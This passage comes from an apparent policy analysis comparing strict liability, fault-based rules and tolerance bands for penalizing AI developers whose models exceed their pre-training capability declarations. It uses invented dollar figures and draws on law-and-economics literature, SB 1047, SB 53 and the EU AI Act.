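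The table below compares penalties for the same developer, again with obligations of $1 million per declared point. Every penalty except the $100 million fixed sum is $40 million for a 10-point excess.

| Penalty | Declared score | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| $4M per point of excess | 68 | 25% |
| $0.4M times the square of the excess | 71 | 19% |
| $40M for any excess | 0 | nearly 100% |
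| $100M for any excess | 79 | 6% |
| $4M per point of excess, $2M per point of shortfall | 60 | 50% |

A squared penalty makes the developer weigh the average size of the excess, so the percentile it declares depends on how uncertain it is. If the spread of its forecast were 6 points instead of 12, it would declare 63, with a 32% chance that the model exceeds that score. Under the linear penalty, it would declare 64 and the chance would remain 25%.

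A fixed penalty has the most erratic effect. A developer that expects to pay it pays no more for a larger excess, so it may as well declare zero and avoid all the obligations. In the example, the developer switches at about $83.5 million, declaring zero when the penalty is $83 million and 77 when it is $84 million.

Charging for shortfalls as well would bring the declaration back to the honest forecast without lowering the $4 million rate. A one-sided penalty of $2 million per point would also do this, but the incentive would be much weaker. With that penalty, understating by 5 points would raise the developer's expected costs by only $0.8 million, compared with $2.5 million under the two-sided penalty. But the two-sided penalty would also charge developers for models that turned out weaker than planned, which harms nobody and happens often even when forecasts are honest.

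### Obligations that start at a threshold

Most real obligations apply in full once a model crosses a threshold, such as the EU's compute threshold. Suppose obligations cost nothing below a declared score of 65 and a flat $40 million at 65 or above, and the penalty is still $4 million per point.

If the developer with an honest forecast of 60 declares just under 65, its expected penalty is $10.8 million, far less than the $40 million cost of the obligations. A developer that expects 70 would also declare just under 65, for an expected penalty of $30.8 million. For one that expects 75, the same declaration would carry an expected penalty of $45.4 million, so it would accept the obligations instead. Developers start accepting the obligations at an honest forecast of about 73.

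A developer that expects only 50 would also declare just under 65, because the higher declaration adds no obligations and makes a penalty less likely. Raising a declaration further above the threshold adds none either, so every developer that accepts the obligations might as well declare 100. In this simplified case, the regulator would see only declarations of 100 and just under 65, however much the real forecasts varied.

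Economists call this clustering bunching and have found it in many fields. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of someone's options changes, from notches, where the level jumps. A risk tier is a notch. The World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of firms that report earnings just below the point where taxes or costly regulations begin. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated fuel-economy ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment under the US Gas Guzzler Tax and fuel-economy labels. A developer can adjust its declaration more easily than a carmaker can adjust a rating, because the carmaker needs a rating for a real car and the developer is only writing down a score for a model that doesn't exist yet.

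Tax researchers detect bunching in large sets of records, but a regulator would have perhaps 10 to 30 declarations a year. With so few, it would struggle to tell whether a cluster of declared scores in the low sixties was suspicious or simply what those companies expected.

A higher penalty would move the switching point. For developers to accept the obligations whenever their honest forecast is 65 or more, the penalty per point has to be about 2.5 times the cost of the obligations divided by the spread. That penalty is $8.4 million here, and it would be $16.7 million if the spread were 6 points. The regulator could also phase in the obligations over several smaller steps, so that developers would gain less by declaring a score just below each one.

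### Declaring too much

A penalty can also be so high that developers declare far more than they expect. At $100 million per point, the developer in the example would accept only a 1% chance of exceeding its declaration and would declare about 88. The regulator then learns less from the declaration, though the extra safeguards may be welcome. A 4-point error in its estimate of the developer's spread would shift the forecast it infers by 9 points, compared with 3 points when the penalty is $4 million. Developers that expected 75 and 90 would both declare 100, and the regulator couldn't tell which model to inspect first.

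Banks have had a similar incentive for decades. They must report transactions that look like money laundering, and US authorities fine them for failing to report laundering but not for reporting innocent transactions. In the model in Takáts (2006), *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, rising fines at first make banks monitor more carefully, and prosecutions increase. Beyond some level, banks report even transactions they think are probably innocent, and investigators can no longer tell from the reports where to look.

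The US figures that Takáts collected fit this pattern. Fines from FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Yearly filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the attacks of September 2001 changed much else about financial policing. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. It found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Stricter oversight therefore doesn't always make useful reports harder to find, though an inspection differs from a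 heavy fine.

One of Takáts's remedies is to charge banks a fee for each report. For AI developers, obligations already work like such a fee, at $1 million per declared point in the example, which is why the developer declares 68 and not 100. Over-declaration is likely to be worst under tiered obligations, because a developer already above a threshold can declare extra points at no cost.

His other remedies are lower fines and a period in which banks that report well face no fines. He also finds that the best fine falls as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a smaller fine deters just as well. The same applies to testing models. If the regulator tested only half of all models, chosen at random, a $4 million penalty would affect the developer's declaration as much as a $2 million one, and it would declare 60. If the regulator later tested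 every model and kept the penalty at $4 million, the developer would declare 68, even though its forecast had not changed.

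## Strict liability: a penalty for every miss

Under strict liability, the regulator has to prove only two numbers, the score the developer declared before training and the score the tester measured afterwards. It subtracts one from the other, multiplies any excess by the penalty per point and sends a bill. At the $4 million per point used so far, the unlucky, careless and understating developers whose models all scored 70 after a declaration of 60 would each owe $40 million, and nobody would read their planning papers. (The dollar figures remain invented.)

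### The economic case

The argument for such a rule comes from work on accidents and pollution. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell count ease of use as a main advantage of strict liability. The authority has to establish only the harm, whereas under a fault-based rule it also has to work out what the party should have done and what it did. For a capability forecast, a fault-based rule would require the authority to find that a careful team would have forecast 69 when this one forecast 60, probably by having experts redo the small-scale experiments.

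Strict liability wouldn't end disputes, because developers would still argue hard about how their models' capabilities were elicited. But a fault-based rule requires the same test, plus an investigation into whether the developer was at fault.

Strict liability also rewards careful forecasting without anyone having to define what counts as careful. Suppose a developer skips its experiments and forecasts 60, when the experiments would have shown 69. It declares 68, and its obligations and expected penalty total about $89 million. If it had run the experiments, it would have declared 77 and the expected total would have been about $84 million, so skipping them cost it about $5 million. If the experiments would instead have shown 51, skipping them would have cost about $3.5 million, mostly for safeguards it didn't need.

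This matters most for care that an inspector can't see. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory with a scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from its exhaust. An inspector can easily check that the scrubber is there but not how well the factory cleans it, so a fault-based rule may cover only its installation. Similarly, a regulator could check that a developer ran small-scale experiments, but not whether its staff took the results seriously.

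The other argument for strict liability is that it reduces the number of risky projects that go ahead. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated this with drivers and pedestrians. If drivers are liable only when careless, careful drivers pay for no accidents, so they have no reason to consider that each extra mile makes an accident more likely, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the accidents they cause even when they are careful, so they drive only when the trip is worth the risk.

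In the example, a developer that declares 68 expects to pay about $7 million in penalties per model. If a training run would earn $5 million after all other costs, the developer would drop the run. Under a fault-based rule, an honest and careful developer would go ahead, because it would expect to pay no penalties.

Dropping that run is a good outcome only if each point of capability that nobody prepared for does roughly $4 million of harm. Shavell's result depends on the payment matching the harm, and the 1980 paper leaves out administrative costs and the burden of bearing risk. Nobody has measured the harm per point for AI, so this part of the case is much weaker than the argument about proof.

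### What honesty costs

A developer that declares its honest forecast exceeds it half the time, by an average of about 0.8 times the spread. If its errors follow a bell curve, its expected penalty is therefore

$$p \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,p\,\sigma$$

where $p$ is the penalty per point and $\sigma$ is the spread. With $4 million and 12 points, this gives the $19 million of the earlier example, compared with about $7 million, plus $8 million in extra obligations, for a declaration of 68.

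All of these amounts except the obligations on the first 60 points grow in proportion to the spread. The last column below shows the extra cost to an uncertain developer that declares its lowest-cost score, compared with a developer that knows its model will score exactly 60.

| Spread | Expected penalty when declaring 60 | Cheapest declaration | Expected penalty there | Total cost of uncertainty |
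|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | $9.6M | 64 | $3.6M | $7.6M |
| 12 points | $19.1M | 68 | $7.2M | $15.3M |
| 18 points | $28.7M | 72 | $10.7M | $22.9M |

A developer that halves its spread from 12 points to 6 saves about $7.6 million on every model, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on more small-scale runs and better records of past errors. The regulator would benefit too, because a declaration based on a narrower forecast is a better guide to the model's capabilities.

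A developer can also narrow its spread by training only models much like its previous ones. The penalty rewards this just as much.

### Bad luck and the size of the rate

A developer that declares 68 pays a penalty on one model in four, and the average penalty is about $29 million. On one model in twenty, the penalty is $47 million or more. Many people would find it unfair to penalize a company this heavily for an honest, careful forecast.

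One reply is to treat the payment as a price. Companies pay for fuel whether or not they use it carelessly, and a developer could likewise pay for unexpected capability without any finding of wrongdoing. For risk-neutral parties, Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer of money that has no social cost in itself and is meant to make people take the harm into account.

This would probably satisfy a company that trained hundreds of models, since good and bad luck would roughly cancel out. For a developer that trained two models a year, luck would take a long time to even out. It would pay nothing in 56% of years, but in about one year in sixteen both models would exceed their declarations and the bill would average $57 million.

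The state could return the proceeds to the developers in equal shares, so that an average developer would get back about what it paid. There would have to be one share per company, because a refund for each model would encourage companies to train more models. With ten companies, each would recover a tenth of its own penalty, which would lower the effective rate to $3.6 million unless the formula excluded a company's own payments from its refund.

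Lowering the rate instead would help developers by letting them prepare less, and it would make penalties for bad luck more common. At $2 million per point, the developer would declare 60, and half of its models would exceed that. Its expected penalty would rise from $7.2 million to $9.6 million, and it would have a one-in-twenty chance of owing at least $39 million, down only from $47 million. The developer would still be nearly $6 million better off, because it would take on $8 million less in obligations.

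### Novel training runs

A developer trying an untested training method has less to base its forecast on. If this widens its spread from 12 points to 18, uncertainty costs it another $7.6 million. Developers will then skip some experiments that would have been worth running.

The higher expected penalty for runs with unpredictable results is partly intended, because those runs are more likely to produce a model that nobody has prepared for. But new methods also teach other researchers something, and the penalty doesn't account for that benefit. It could therefore discourage the most useful research along with the most dangerous.

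A developer can reduce its expected penalty by testing the new method on a mid-sized model first, which should narrow the forecast for the large one. The remaining effect depends on the size of the penalty relative to the value of a training run, which can't be determined from invented figures.

### Small and cautious developers

A $47 million bill could put a small company out of business, though it would only inconvenience a very large one. A small developer with $50 million left after meeting the obligations for a declaration of 68 would face about a 4% chance of a penalty it couldn't pay. To cut that chance to 1%, it would have to declare about 78. This would raise its average costs by about $4 million and give the regulator a declaration 18 points above the company's honest forecast.

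Polinsky and Shavell regard risk aversion as a reason to prefer fault-based liability, because parties that meet the standard of care pay nothing and so don't bear the risk of a large fine. Under strict liability, the best fine tends to be lower for risk-averse parties, because they are easier to deter and suffer more from the uncertainty. In AI, this argument applies to only a few companies, which would be the newest competitors.

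With insurance, the developer could pay a steady premium instead of an uncertain penalty. An insurer that knew the developer's honest forecast would charge about $7 million to cover a declaration of 68, $19 million for 60 and $45 million for 50, before its own costs and profit. The developer would still declare 68, but without the risk of ruin. An insurer that didn't know the forecast couldn't set these prices, and if it charged a flat premium, the developer would do best to declare zero and let the insurer pay the penalty.

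The insurer would therefore demand the internal planning papers that the regulator never had to read. Its review would probably still be easier than a public investigation, because the insurer can refuse to sell a policy and doesn't have to prove anything in court. But the review would bring back some of the work that strict liability avoids by not requiring proof of fault.

The market would also be small. If an insurer covered 20 models a year at $7.2 million each, it would collect about $143 million, and its payouts would vary by about $77 million from year to year even if the misses were independent. A training method that spread through the industry could make most of the 20 exceed their declarations at once. Because of that risk, insurers would charge well above the expected penalty, if they offered cover at all.

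### When the developer can't pay

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Such people take too little care and start too many risky projects. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses they would never have had to pay.

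In the example, suppose the company trains its model in a subsidiary that holds only $60 million, and the parent pays for any obligations. If the subsidiary declares 67, its obligations and expected penalty come to about $75 million. If it declares zero, the penalty is enormous, but the regulator can collect only $60 million. Declaring zero is therefore cheaper for a company with so little to lose, and the regulator gets no warning. A small company that fears bankruptcy, by contrast, declares too much.

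In Shavell's 1986 model, this problem is less severe under a fault-based rule, because a party that takes proper care escapes liability entirely and so gains more by taking care. But the model treats care as an effort that costs no money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care does cost money, parties that can't pay full damages take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. A company close to bankruptcy would lose the money anyway if it had to pay damages, so spending it on care is effectively cheaper. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that either rule can work better. Careful forecasting costs money, mainly for experiments and computing time, so inability to pay is not a clear reason to prefer fault.

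There is reason to make sure that developers can pay their penalties, by requiring either liability insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance works better when insurers can see how much care their customers take. When they can't, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, and an asset requirement may be better. The care that goes into a forecast is hard to see from outside, which favors an asset requirement.

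In the example, an $80 million deposit before training would be enough to make declaring zero cost more than declaring 68, and it would cover the penalty for about 99% of models declared at 68. However, the requirement also excludes companies that have worthwhile projects but can't raise the money. Shavell finds that, for this reason, the best requirement is below the full possible harm.

### Liability for harm

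Most proposals for strict liability in AI concern harm. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of the most advanced models be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, with compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power. A forecast penalty would instead depend on how far a model's score exceeded the developer's declaration. A developer whose model scored 20 points above its declaration would owe $80 million even if the model never hurt anyone. The developer would owe nothing under this rule for a model that matched its declaration, even if the model then helped someone attack a power grid.

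A similar choice arises in Polinsky and Shavell's example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The authority can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using it at all. The fines deter equally well, but the owner is more likely to be able to pay the smaller one. A penalty for exceeding a forecast resembles the $1 million fine because the regulator can collect it before any disaster, without having to prove that a particular model caused a particular loss.

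However, the authority can set the $1 million only because it knows the odds and the damage, and no one knows these for a point on an AI test. Liability for harm also gives a developer a financial reason to make its model safer, which the forecast penalty alone does not, because safeguards leave the measured capability unchanged.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) come closer to proposing liability for forecasts. They want developers held accountable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and also liable if their safety claims are "later falsified". But a safety claim is a promise that a model will stay within certain limits, and its developer should be nearly certain of it, whereas an honest capability forecast proves too low half the time.

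### A working example in electricity

European electricity companies already pay strict charges for departing from their schedules. *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019) makes all market participants financially responsible for the imbalances they cause, which are roughly the differences between the electricity they scheduled and what they delivered or used. This rule includes no test of fault, so a wind farm that relied on the best available weather forecast pays on the same terms as one that guessed.

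Countries may exempt only three groups:

- demonstration projects for innovative technologies, for as long as the demonstration requires
- renewable plants below 400 kilowatts, or below 200 kilowatts if they began operating in 2026 or later
- plants that receive approved state aid and began operating before 4 July 2019

A country that exempts someone has to make another market participant responsible for the cost. Neither bad luck nor a careful forecast is grounds for an exemption. A similar exemption for innovative AI projects would be riskier, because it would cover the training runs most likely to produce surprises.

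The electricity rules show that an industry can operate under strict charges for honest errors, but generators can absorb bad luck far more easily than AI developers can. A wind farm has about 35,000 settlement periods a year at the standard length of 15 minutes. If each period's charge were as variable as the AI developer's penalties and independent of the others, the farm's yearly total would typically vary by little more than 1%. Weather errors last for hours, so the charges aren't fully independent, but even with one independent error a day the total would vary by about 13%, compared with about 170% for a developer with two models a year.

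Generators can also correct their forecasts shortly before delivery. Since January 2026, cross-border electricity trading has generally had to stay open until at least 30 minutes before delivery, which lets a wind farm adjust its position as the weather becomes clearer. A regulator could similarly let AI developers raise their declarations during training if they took on the added obligations immediately. But a change in the last week of training would leave the regulator little time to prepare.

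Electricity also has a market price, and the European Union requires the charge to reflect "the real-time value of energy". An AI regulator would have to choose its $4 million by judgment. And one wind farm's surplus can make up for another's shortfall, so a generator can hand its responsibility to a company that combines many plants and pays only for the net error. AI developers can't pool their misses this way, because one company's disappointing model doesn't reduce the danger from another's unexpectedly strong one.

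## Fault-based liability: penalizing careless or dishonest forecasts

Under a fault-based rule, exceeding the declared score only triggers an inquiry. The developer pays if its forecast was dishonest or careless, so an unlucky developer can owe nothing even when its model scores 20 points above the declaration. Whether it avoids a penalty depends on how the law defines fault and who has to prove it.

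### Dishonest, careless or presumed careless

A legislature could penalize only developers that knowingly declare false forecasts. The regulator would then have to prove that the developer expected more than it declared, like the understating developer that had 69 in its planning papers and declared 60. The best evidence is probably the paper the board relied on to approve the budget, because a company has little reason to deceive itself about how to spend its own money. Individual researchers' forecasts are weaker evidence, because a large developer may have a dozen, ranging from 55 to 75, and can say that it believed the forecast of 60.

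Under a carelessness standard, the developer's beliefs do not matter. The regulator has to prove that a competent team with the same information would have forecast a higher score. The useful evidence is the small-scale training results, the curves that staff fitted to them, and the record of how earlier forecasts turned out.

The legislator could also presume carelessness whenever a model exceeds its declared forecast. The regulator would then have to prove only that this happened, and the developer would have to show that it made the forecast with care. Both sides would rely on the same files as under the carelessness standard, but gaps in them would count against the developer.

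| Standard | What the regulator proves | What the developer proves | Who pays in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The developer expected more than it declared | Nothing | The understating developer |
| Carelessness | A competent team would have forecast more | Nothing | The understating and careless developers |
| Presumed carelessness | The model exceeded its declaration | It forecast with care | The understating and careless developers, and the unlucky one if its records are poor |

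A presumption of fault would mostly catch honest developers. Suppose that one developer in ten (an invented share) declares 10 points less than its honest forecast, that the rest declare honestly, and that all have the 12-point spread used so far. Half of the honest developers' models and 80% of the understating developers' models then exceed their declarations. Understating developers account for only about 15% of all misses and about a third of misses of more than 20 points. A presumption therefore makes sense only if an honest developer can rebut it easily, for example with a file it had to keep anyway.

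### How often the regulator has to prove a lie

A penalty for knowing falsehood deters only if the regulator can prove enough of the lies. Take the earlier invented figures of $1 million in obligations per declared point and $4 million per point of excess, and assume that an honest declaration never leads to a penalty. A developer that declares its honest 60 pays $60 million in obligations and nothing else. Each point by which it understates saves $1 million and adds about one point to the average excess, at least when the understatement is large. If $c$ is the cost of obligations per point, $p$ the penalty per point and $q$ the chance that the regulator proves the lie, honesty is cheaper when

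$$q \ge \frac{c}{p}$$

which is one case in four here. If the regulator could prove only one lie in five, declaring zero would cost the developer about $48 million and honesty would still cost $60 million. Raising the penalty for a proven lie to $10 million per point would lower the required rate to one in ten.

Even one in ten may be hard to reach. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is difficult to prove. A lie about a forecast is even harder to prove, because no fact existed to contradict the forecast when the developer made it.

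### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believed a low forecast but had skipped the experiments needed to support it would fail the reasonableness test.

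Legislators added this exception late, in a set of changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. The statute doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. California courts usually require the party claiming an exception to prove it applies, so a developer would probably have to disclose internal records. Only the Attorney General can sue, under § 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), and the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

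SB 53 doesn't require capability forecasts, so this matters only if a developer volunteers one. A predicted score on a programming test probably wouldn't count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but a published assurance that the next model won't be able to help build a biological weapon probably would. The law also makes it easier to learn what a company expected. Employees can report violations to the Attorney General, and developers may not retaliate against them, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The protection covers staff who assess the most serious risks but not contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

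Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the same two words in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 data-protection case. It held that an authority may fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, even if the authority does not show that management knew. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, the Commission could fine an AI provider without evidence of what its management knew.

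No EU rule requires a forecast to come true, so a developer can be penalized for negligence only if it gets the supporting facts wrong. If it tells the Commission, in answer to a formal request, that its small-scale runs pointed to 60 when they pointed to 69, it has supplied incorrect information. It can be fined even if the mistake was unintentional, as long as it was avoidable.

US securities law has dealt with honest but wrong forecasts for longer. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue over a company's forecast generally must prove that the company actually knew it was false or misleading. The company is also protected if it labeled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. These protections don't apply to cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or to initial public offerings. SEC Rule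 175, adopted in 1979, protects forecasts that a company made in good faith and with a reasonable basis, which is close to the wording of SB 53.

Congress wanted companies to publish more forecasts, and they apparently did. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical firms and found that they issued forecasts more often after the 1995 act, especially firms at higher risk of lawsuits. Capability declarations would be compulsory, so a regulator would have less need to encourage them with generous protection. Protecting forecasts that carry warnings would be especially damaging, because every developer could declare 60, attach a page on the uncertainty of scaling laws, and pay no penalty.

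The same body of law sometimes presumes carelessness. If a company sells new securities using a registration statement with a material falsehood, its directors and underwriters are liable to investors unless they prove that they took reasonable care, which for most of the document means a reasonable investigation. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how they formed it. A capability declaration should therefore include the experiments and assumptions behind the forecast. A regulator will find it much easier to prove that a list of experiments is false than that the forecast is, because the forecast is an opinion.

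### SB 1047's judgment before training

The closest precedent for a fault-based rule on capability forecasts is California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar expected performance. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications of the model.

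A developer could reach this "positive safety determination" if the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a determination. In effect, this was a forecast of test scores before training. A low forecast could spare the developer from having to put security protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol in place before training began.

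The February draft gave no specific protection to a developer that was wrong in good faith. The developer certified its determination under penalty of perjury, so a knowing lie was a crime. An honest developer could still be penalized if its determination was "unreasonable", meaning that it ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standard-setting bodies, had identified it by the time the developer released its model. This cutoff is odd because the developer made its determination before training. If it made its forecast in January, a competitor discovered a dangerous ability in August and the model came out in October, the August discovery could count against the January forecast.

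A month later, an amendment added protection for honest mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the 20 March version, a developer that made a "good faith error" would count as complying, and owe no penalty for the error, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the requirements it had skipped.

However, the committee added that a developer relying on an unreasonable determination still had to meet its duties. The California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024 contains both provisions, which left it unclear what would happen to a developer that was honest but careless. The Legislature's revision of 16 April resolved this by providing that a good-faith error, once reported, was not unreasonable. It also made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". In effect, legislators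 had moved from penalizing carelessness to penalizing mainly dishonesty and late reporting, unless a court read some duty of care into "good faith".

The 30-day limit would also have caused problems. Developers without an exemption had to test their models for hazardous capabilities when training ended, but the bill didn't explicitly require this of exempt developers, who only had to reevaluate capabilities and safeguards periodically. An honest developer could easily have missed the deadline because it hadn't checked its model, and one that suspected an error had a reason not to check. The civil penalty was also capped at a percentage of the model's development cost and wasn't tied to the size of the error.

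Industry disliked the requirement from the start. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". At an Assembly committee hearing recorded by CalMatters, Wiener agreed to remove the exemption, so developers would no longer make a formal judgment before training that could prove right or wrong. Amendments in August went further, limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk and removing the penalty of perjury, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

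Critics claimed that developers could go to jail for guessing wrong. Brookings quotes Wiener's reply: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court decided what counted as a good-faith error in a capability forecast.

### When developers can't tell what counts as careful

If a court or regulator decides afterwards whether a forecast was careful, the developer has to guess how much care will be enough. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Craswell and Calfee showed that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little, even if the parties are risk-neutral and damages equal the harm. A careless party may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But taking a little more care also lowers the chance of being found at fault and having to pay full damages, which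 strengthens the incentive.

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose that a developer declares its honest forecast and spends $x$ million on small-scale experiments. The more it spends, the narrower its spread, and if it had to pay for every excess its expected penalty would be $10 + 36/x$ million. At $4 million of spending this is $19 million, the figure for a 12-point spread. Under strict liability the developer would spend $6 million, because beyond that another dollar of experiments saves less than a dollar of penalties. Under a fault-based rule, its expected cost is

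$$x + \left[1 - F(x)\right]\left(10 + \frac{36}{x}\right)$$

where $F(x)$ is the chance that the court accepts spending of $x$ as careful.

If everyone knows that the standard is $6 million, the developer spends exactly that. If the court's standard follows a bell curve around $6 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, the developer spends about $7.9 million, because each extra experiment greatly reduces its chance of losing. If the court's decision is nearly random and the developer's spending hardly affects it, the developer spends only about $4.2 million. This fits the general pattern in Craswell and Calfee's paper, in which modest uncertainty tends to cause overcompliance and great uncertainty tends to cause undercompliance.

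Rulings under a new rule on capability forecasts would probably be hard to predict at first. Courts can judge a surgeon against thousands of other surgeons, but perhaps 5 to 15 companies train the most advanced models, and they don't publish how they forecast. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have had juries consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how carefully the developer had investigated, documented and measured risks given the state of the art. Comparing a developer with its competitors works badly if all of them forecast carelessly.

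The regulator could reduce developers' uncertainty about what they must do by publishing a checklist, which might include a minimum number of small-scale runs, a stated margin of error and a comparison with the developer's last three forecasts. But the checklist would go out of date quickly, because new training methods keep changing what a good forecast has to include.

### Judging a forecast after the result

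People judging a missed forecast already know that the model did better than expected, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four outcomes. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

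In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the same effect on findings of negligence. Some participants reviewed evidence as if at an administrative hearing and decided whether a city should take a precaution against flooding; 24% thought it necessary. Others reviewed matching evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group, given a procedure designed to counteract hindsight, judged no differently from the ordinary trial group.

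Professional judges are also susceptible to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich had 167 federal magistrate judges read about a case and told each of three groups a different result on appeal. The judges then picked the result they would have considered most likely beforehand. Without hindsight bias, the shares picking the result they had been told should add up to about 100% across the three groups, but they added up to 172%.

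The effect isn't always this strong. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. In an experiment by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), judges who knew that a police search had turned up evidence ruled much the same way on whether police had grounds for it as judges who didn't know. Detailed case law on searches may have helped them disregard the outcome. A new rule on AI forecasts would have no case law, so the flood experiment is probably the better guide.

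Hindsight would push a fault-based rule toward strict liability. In the running example, a developer with an honest forecast of 60 has about a 5% chance of a score of 80 or more. When that happens, investigators will find an early experiment that suggested a higher score and ask why nobody acted on it, even though similar results in other years turned out to mean nothing. The regulator would pay for an investigation and often reach the same result as if it had simply subtracted the forecast from the score.

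Warning reviewers about hindsight bias doesn't seem to be enough. A better remedy is to have outside experts rate the forecast before anyone tests the model. They would have to review every forecast, not just those that prove too low. But honest forecasts prove too low about half the time, so this would only roughly double the number of reviews, to perhaps 10 to 30 a year.

### What a developer gains from doing better

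A fault-based rule can give a regulator better information than strict liability, because a developer that can safely declare its honest forecast has no reason to add a margin against bad luck. Under strict liability, two developers that both expected 60 could declare 74 and 52 because their obligations cost different amounts. If the fault-based rule worked perfectly, both would declare 60, and the regulator could compare them directly.

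The developer would also save about $15 million per model compared with strict liability. But if each unprepared point does $4 million of harm, as in the example, a careful developer that declares 60 pays nothing for about $19 million of expected harm, which falls on others. The regulator could respond by requiring developers to prepare for a score somewhat higher than the one they declare.

A carelessness standard gives developers less incentive than strict liability to improve their forecasts. Under strict liability, cutting the spread from 12 points to 6 saves the developer about $7.6 million per model. Under a carelessness standard, a developer that already passes avoids no penalties by making the same cut, so it will do so only if better forecasts help its own planning. The same applies to care that nobody can document, such as thinking hard about experimental results.

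The regulator also needs people who can tell a good forecast from a bad one, and most of them work for the companies under review. It needs the companies' internal forecasts too, but using them as evidence gives staff a reason to stop writing them down. Researchers could share their real forecasts only in conversation, or a company could route its forecasts through lawyers to keep them confidential.

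A filing requirement would make it harder for developers to hide what they knew. Before training, each developer could file its forecast, small-scale results and budget paper with the regulator, under seal if necessary. If the model later exceeded the declared forecast and the file turned out to be incomplete, the regulator could presume carelessness. The file would also give honest developers dated proof of what they knew. A dishonest developer could still prepare a second set of forecasts for the file, but its spending would have to match them. For example, a company that told the regulator to expect a score of 60 but ordered computing capacity to serve a model scoring 69 would have to explain the difference.

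## Tolerance bands: no penalty for small misses

A tolerance band sets a margin above the declared capability within which a miss carries no penalty. It spares most unlucky developers, and applying it only requires subtracting the declared capability from the measured one. Under a fault-based rule, someone has to review a developer's files before excusing it. But a developer that knows the margin before it declares can declare less capability than it expects and still avoid a penalty if the result falls within the margin.

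### How a band changes the bill

The only change to the running example is a tolerance band of 19.7 points. The dollar figures are still invented. If an honest developer's forecasts have a 12-point spread, its models will exceed them by more than 19.7 points one time in twenty. How wide a band should be depends on how far honest forecasts scatter.

The mildest design works like an insurance deductible, and the developer pays $4 million only for each point beyond the band. If it declares its honest forecast of 60 and the model scores 85, it pays for 5.3 points, or about $21 million, where strict liability would have cost it $100 million. Its expected penalty is

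$$p\,E[(m-d-b)^+]$$

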